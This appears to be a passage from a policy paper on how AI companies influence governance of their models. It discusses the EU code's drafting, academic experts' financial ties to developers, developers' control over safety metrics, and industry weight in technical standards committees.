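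Birhane and colleagues say the EU code was weakened at every stage until protections for human rights became optional. The drafts support this claim on discrimination, but the duties on outside assessment and incident reports survived. News analyses would tend to miss provisions like these, because journalists rarely write about clauses that were kept.

Debate over the codes has paid less attention to independent experts' financial ties to industry. Academic capture came up in ten of the 17 interviews, and the EU code relied on outside academics as chairs. The AI Office's criterion of financial independence would exclude someone with shares in a developer, but might admit a researcher whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants or computing power. Any regulator that uses outside scientists to offset industry's knowledge would need to ask about both kinds of tie.

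Companies' control over measurement is another neglected channel of influence. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies shape policy by choosing the metrics for safety or fairness, which can be misleading substitutes for the actual harm. This weakens the suggestion, drawn from Australian telecoms, that industry could safely write the rules on how to run a test. A developer that chooses what a test measures can make a demanding pass mark easy to reach. Industry could still help with practical matters, such as how evaluators connect to a model, while independent specialists decide which abilities to test.

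The experts also worried about private bodies doing regulatory work, because auditors may depend on the companies they assess and industry can afford to send more people to the committees that write technical standards. One interviewee suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing those committees. The EU intends technical standards to replace its code, so a company that lost an argument with the chairs in 2025 may be able to raise it again in a standards committee, which campaigners find harder to follow.
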